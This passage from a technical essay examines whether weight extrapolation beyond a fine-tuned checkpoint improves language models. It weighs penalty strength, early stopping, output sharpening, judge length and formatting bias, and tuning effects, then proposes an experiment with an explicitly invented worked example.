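The chat model had gone too far for calibration and MMLU-Pro, but not for mathematics, instruction following or toxicity. The GPQA value is uncertain because scores between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 differ by only about a point. Hu and colleagues also extrapolated this model beyond λ = 1. Every score they tested was worse at λ = 1.1 than at λ = 1, though they did not test ToxiGen there. By λ = 2, the mathematics score had fallen to 0.6%. Their λ = 0 is the pretrained model, so extrapolating also extends the large changes made by supervised fine-tuning, and ExPO usually failed on such changes too. The results therefore do not rule out that preference fine-tuning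 stopped short relative to a supervised checkpoint.

A small move back toward the reference can lose much of the improvement from fine-tuning. At λ = 0.9, the ToxiGen score was 58.2%, so undoing a tenth of the change in the weights lost about two thirds of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score fell from 49.0% to 35.8% over the same step.

A blend of two good models can also be worse than either. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) interpolated between two versions of Qwen3-4B in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, one that answers directly (λ = 0) and one that reasons at length (λ = 1). At λ = 0.8, the blend matched the reasoning model on competition mathematics (80.5% compared with 80.4%) while using 23% fewer tokens. At λ = 0.5, it followed instructions correctly only 68.8% of the time, well below the 83.5% and 86.6% of the two originals. Neither original is the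 other's starting point, so the result is a warning about interpolation in general.

A single model can also be short of the best λ on one measure and past it on another, as the adapter that Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained for Qwen2.5-7B was. Here λ = 0 is the adapter's reference. Their scores at five values from 0 to 2 also give the best λ for someone who cares about both AlpacaEval and grade-school mathematics:

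| What counts | Best λ tested |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate only | 2 |
| Second turn of MT-Bench only | 0.5 |
| Mathematics only | 0 |
| AlpacaEval and mathematics equally | 1.5 |
| AlpacaEval, with mathematics counting double | 1 |
| AlpacaEval, with mathematics counting triple | 0 |

The same adapter therefore undershoots, overshoots or is about right, depending on how heavily a point on the mathematics test is weighted against a point of win rate. When the mathematics point counts twice as much, the trained model is already the best compromise, although each test alone has a different best λ.

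A single λ can only trade these measures against each other because, as with ridge regression, one common factor cannot correct different parts of the change by different amounts. Dividing the layers into three groups, as Lin and colleagues do, relaxes this limit a little. Changing the training data can relax it further, as extra multi-turn conversations did for the adapter. A developer who can adjust only λ must first decide which losses are acceptable. If toxicity must not rise, for example, the Gemma results rule out even the smallest move back toward the reference that was tested, however much it would improve calibration.

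## Telling shrinkage apart from other causes of the gains

If a model scores higher at λ = 1.5 than at λ = 1, its training undershot by that measure, but the KL penalty may not be the cause. Training may have stopped too soon. Extrapolation may have made the output less random, or produced longer, more heavily formatted answers that some judges favour. The researchers may also have searched for a good λ without tuning the original model comparably.

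### What each explanation predicts

A simple model separates the effect of the penalty from that of early stopping. Take one direction in the weights, along which the reward rises at a constant rate of 1 and the KL divergence has a curvature of 1. Under gradient flow from the reference, the policy has moved a distance of (1 − e^(−βt))/β after time t. If true quality peaks at a distance of 20, the best extrapolation factor is

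$$\lambda^* = \frac{20\,\beta}{1-e^{-\beta t}}.$$

| β | Best λ at t = 5 | t = 20 | t = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.36 |

In short runs, the best λ depends mainly on training time. At t = 5, making β 20 times larger raises it by only about half. By t = 80, the same change raises it elevenfold, because most of these policies are close to the optimum of the penalised objective, where the best λ is proportional to β. With no penalty, the best λ is 20/t, so any value above 1 comes from stopping early. If the penalty alone caused undershoot, the best λ for a loss without a reference would be 1.

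Retraining at β/λ is a more direct test of whether the penalty or training time was the main restraint. At β = 0.05 and t = 5, the policy has moved 4.4, and extrapolating to λ = 2 increases that to 8.8. Retraining for the same time at half the penalty moves it only 4.7. By t = 80, retraining reaches 34.6 and extrapolation 39.3. Retraining therefore reproduces most of the movement that extrapolation adds if the penalty was the main restraint, but very little of it if training time was.

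Changing the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, can test for sharpening. Temperatures below 1 make the most likely tokens even more likely. Suppose preference training only multiplied the reference model's logits by 1.5. Extrapolating to λ = 2 would multiply them by 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, which is the same as sampling from the trained model at a temperature of 0.75. If sharpening explains a gain, lowering the temperature at λ = 1 should match it.

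If a gain arises because the judge favors longer or formatted answers, prompting the original model for such answers should produce a similar gain, and accuracy on questions with checkable answers should not improve. A gain that comes from tuning the settings should shrink on new prompts with a different judge. Luck alone can produce a modest apparent gain. If five settings are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.2 points too high on average.

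### Penalty or training time

The ExPO results on partly trained models fit the early-stopping explanation. The best λ fell from 9.0 after a tenth of the training to 1.3 after a full pass. These runs all used the same β, so they can't show whether the best λ also rises with the penalty.

Results for other losses suggest that extrapolation can help even when the loss has no penalty toward a reference model. Of the seven methods that *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* compares on Mistral and Llama-3, four (SimPO, CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF) have no reference model in the loss. Their best λ averages 1.35, where λ = 1 means no extrapolation, and their average gain in reward score is 0.29. For the three methods with a reference model (IPO, KTO and R-DPO), the averages are 1.33 and 0.23, counting the one model that did not improve as λ = 1. The search stopped at 1.5, which was the best value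 for five of the models, so the small differences between the groups mean little. But if the penalty were the only cause of the gains, the average best λ for the methods without a reference model should have been close to 1.

Retraining with a weaker penalty has given mixed results. For Reddit summaries, it reproduced the gain DeRa had predicted, so the penalty probably held that policy back. For Qwen2.5-7B, halving β gained far less than extrapolating to λ = 2, as in the short runs of the simple model.

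The effect of β also depends on how the model is trained. When Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained only their one-layer adapter on Qwen2.5-7B, halving β raised the length-controlled win rate from 17.5% to 25.7%. At a learning rate ten times higher, the same change lowered it from 20.7% to 19.9%. They ran each setting only once, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

### Sharper output

A lower temperature can't explain the gains that Zhu, Xie and colleagues found on chat benchmarks, because they already picked the most likely token every time. The ExPO team sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so sharpening the distribution could still have had some effect. But a lower temperature would probably not have helped. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports the reward of several aligned models at different temperatures, measured by a stronger reward model. All of them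 scored highest at 0.7 and considerably lower at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0.

Results on other tasks give little reason to expect large gains from lowering the sampling temperature. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested nine models on multiple-choice problems and found no significant difference in accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model continued Shakespeare's sonnets, and its text matched the originals worst at 0.5, the lowest temperature tested.

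Sharpening can also apply to whole responses. Raising the probability of each complete response to a power α above 1, then rescaling, gives the power distribution. Lowering the temperature does not produce this distribution, because it adjusts each token without accounting for what could follow. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that approximate sampling from a base model's power distribution nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and sometimes beat it on other tasks. Sharpening is therefore a serious alternative explanation for gains in reasoning.

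Later experiments weaken the case. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the existing samplers do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of compute. Generating several candidates and repeatedly keeping the most likely ones helped about as much. Fine-tuning models to match the distribution at α = 4 beat low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks.

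In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used the same training method to compare sharpening with rewarding correct answers. They sharpened Qwen2.5-3B by rewarding responses that had high probability under the original model. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.5% at an early checkpoint but only 19.6% at the end, compared with a final 66.9% when correctness was rewarded. The sharpened model collapsed because short responses tend to have higher total probability. When they left the end-of-response token out of the likelihood and fixed the length, the final accuracy was 60.0%.

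This bias toward short responses gives another way to test for sharpening. In the ExPO experiments, the best extrapolations of the 10% and 20% models roughly doubled the length of their answers, whereas whole-response sharpening should shorten them. In the DeepScaleR experiments, Zhu, Xie and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, and the answers became shorter as λ rose. Sharpening could account for part of the small gain there, although DeepScaleR's own training had already shortened its answers.

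### Judges that reward length and style

Controlling win rates for length reduces the benefit of longer answers but doesn't remove it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama-3-8B trained to write to a requested length. Changing only the requested length varied the model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. ExPO's average gain on the same measure was 2.1 points across twelve released models, so a change in length could have produced a gain of that size.

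Formatting may matter more. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and one in plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so a fair judge would score zero. Four of the judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

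Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their length correction doesn't remove other biases, including a judge's preference for lists and for its own outputs. Neither the ExPO paper nor the DeRa paper reports how formatting changes with λ. If DPO taught a model to use more lists, extrapolation would probably add even more, and the length-controlled score could rise without the content improving.

Researchers disagree about how strongly current judges favour length. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench answers and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). Soumik instead expanded answers to about 2.8 times their length and scored the preference for the longer version in the same way as for markdown. The two projects had several judges in common:

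| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for expanded answers (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The longer of two ordinary answers is sometimes better and sometimes worse, which may hide a judge's preference for padding. Soumik's test is closer to extrapolation, where the same model answers the same prompt at greater length. The direction of the bias also depends on the judge, so a second judge from another model family is a useful check.

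Retraining does not solve this problem, because the same judge scores the retrained model. In the Reddit experiment, Liu, Guo and colleagues randomised the order of the summaries but did not correct the win rates for length. If the judge, PaLM 2, favoured longer summaries, and a weaker penalty made the summaries longer, the win rates of both DeRa and retraining would have risen.

### Tuning λ but not the baseline

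A lucky choice of λ explains little of ExPO's gain on AlpacaEval for the partly trained models, because the team chose λ using a reward model on other prompts, then evaluated the results with a different judge. The comparison of seven training methods lacks this safeguard, so its smallest gains, such as 0.02 for RRHF on Mistral, could easily be selection effects.

Separate prompts do not protect against a bias that the reward model and the judge share. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) finds that length bias is common in Bradley–Terry reward models. A reward model with this bias will tend to select a λ that makes answers longer, and a judge with the same bias will then score those answers higher. The original model did not benefit from such a selection, so a fair baseline would get a similar search over temperature, prompt wording and checkpoints.

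Tuning is a weak explanation for the large gain on Qwen2.5-7B. Zhu, Xie and colleagues report only one DeRa setting for that model, λ = 2, but tried four combinations of β and learning rate for ordinary DPO. The best of those four still scored almost 10 points below the extrapolated model.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A developer could train DPO models at β = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, for a quarter of a pass, one pass and four passes over the data. SimPO models trained for the same three lengths would show what happens without a reference model. The ExPO team reported 12 GPU-hours per pass for a 7B model, so the nine DPO runs would take about 190 GPU-hours. Testing one λ took that team about 5 minutes, so sweeping λ for each model would add little time.

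For each model, the sweep should run from λ = 0.5 to λ = 3. ExPO's search on released models started at 1.1, so it could not have shown that fine-tuning had moved a model too far. The developer would use one reward model's scores on a development set to choose λ, with a limit set in advance on how far scores may fall on ability tests such as mathematics.

A judge from a different model family would then compare the chosen model with the original on new prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. Its scores would need a control for length. Stripping the markdown from both answers would also show how much of the gain depends on formatting. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) proposes a stricter length control, which compares each answer with a baseline answer of similar length.

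The judge also needs to be checked against human judgments on the task being studied. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the objectively correct answer.

The comparison models, which matter as much as the sweep, should include the original model at its best temperature, the original model prompted to write as much as the extrapolated one, a model retrained at β/λ for the same number of steps, and a model trained at the original β for λ times as many steps. Several random seeds are necessary because a gain of 1 or 2 points would be hard to tell from noise. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) reports standard deviations of about 1 point for AlpacaEval scores, even without variation between training runs.

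### A hypothetical sweep

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has trained a model for one pass at β = 0.1 and will accept a loss of at most two points in mathematics. The development set gives these results:

| λ | Reward score | Average length in tokens | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 300 | 42 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 340 | 41 |
| 1.5 | 5.8 | 390 | 40 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 470 | 36 |
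| 2.5 | 6.2 | 610 | 30 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 950 | 18 |

The reward score alone would select λ = 2.5, where answers are 80% longer and mathematics has dropped by 11 points. With the limit on mathematics, the choice is λ = 1.5. The independent judge then scores that model and the comparison models on new prompts. The standard error of the difference between any two rows, including variation between seeds, is 1.2 points:

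| Model | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Original, λ = 1 | 18.0 |
| Extrapolated, λ = 1.5 | 21.6 |
| Original at its best temperature | 18.5 |
| Original, prompted to write 390 tokens | 19.1 |
| Retrained at β = 0.067, same number of steps | 18.9 |
| Retrained at β = 0.1, 1.5 times as many steps | 21.2 |

Extrapolation adds 3.6 points, three times the standard error. Temperature accounts for very little of this. Length may account for about 1 point, which leaves 2.5, or roughly two standard errors. The weaker penalty recovers only 0.9 points, less than the standard error, while longer training recovers 3.2. By this measure, the original model therefore seems to have undershot, mainly because training stopped too soon.

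The rest of the grid results could still contradict this reading. If they support it, with the best λ falling from 3 after a quarter of a pass to 1 after four passes and changing little with β, the developer should leave β at 0.1 and train the next model for longer. For the current model, λ = 1.5 is a reasonable choice if it also meets the mathematics limit on new problems, since it needs no further training and does about as well as the longer run. A weaker penalty would have been the better remedy if retraining at β = 0.067 had scored 21.2 and the longer run 18.9.
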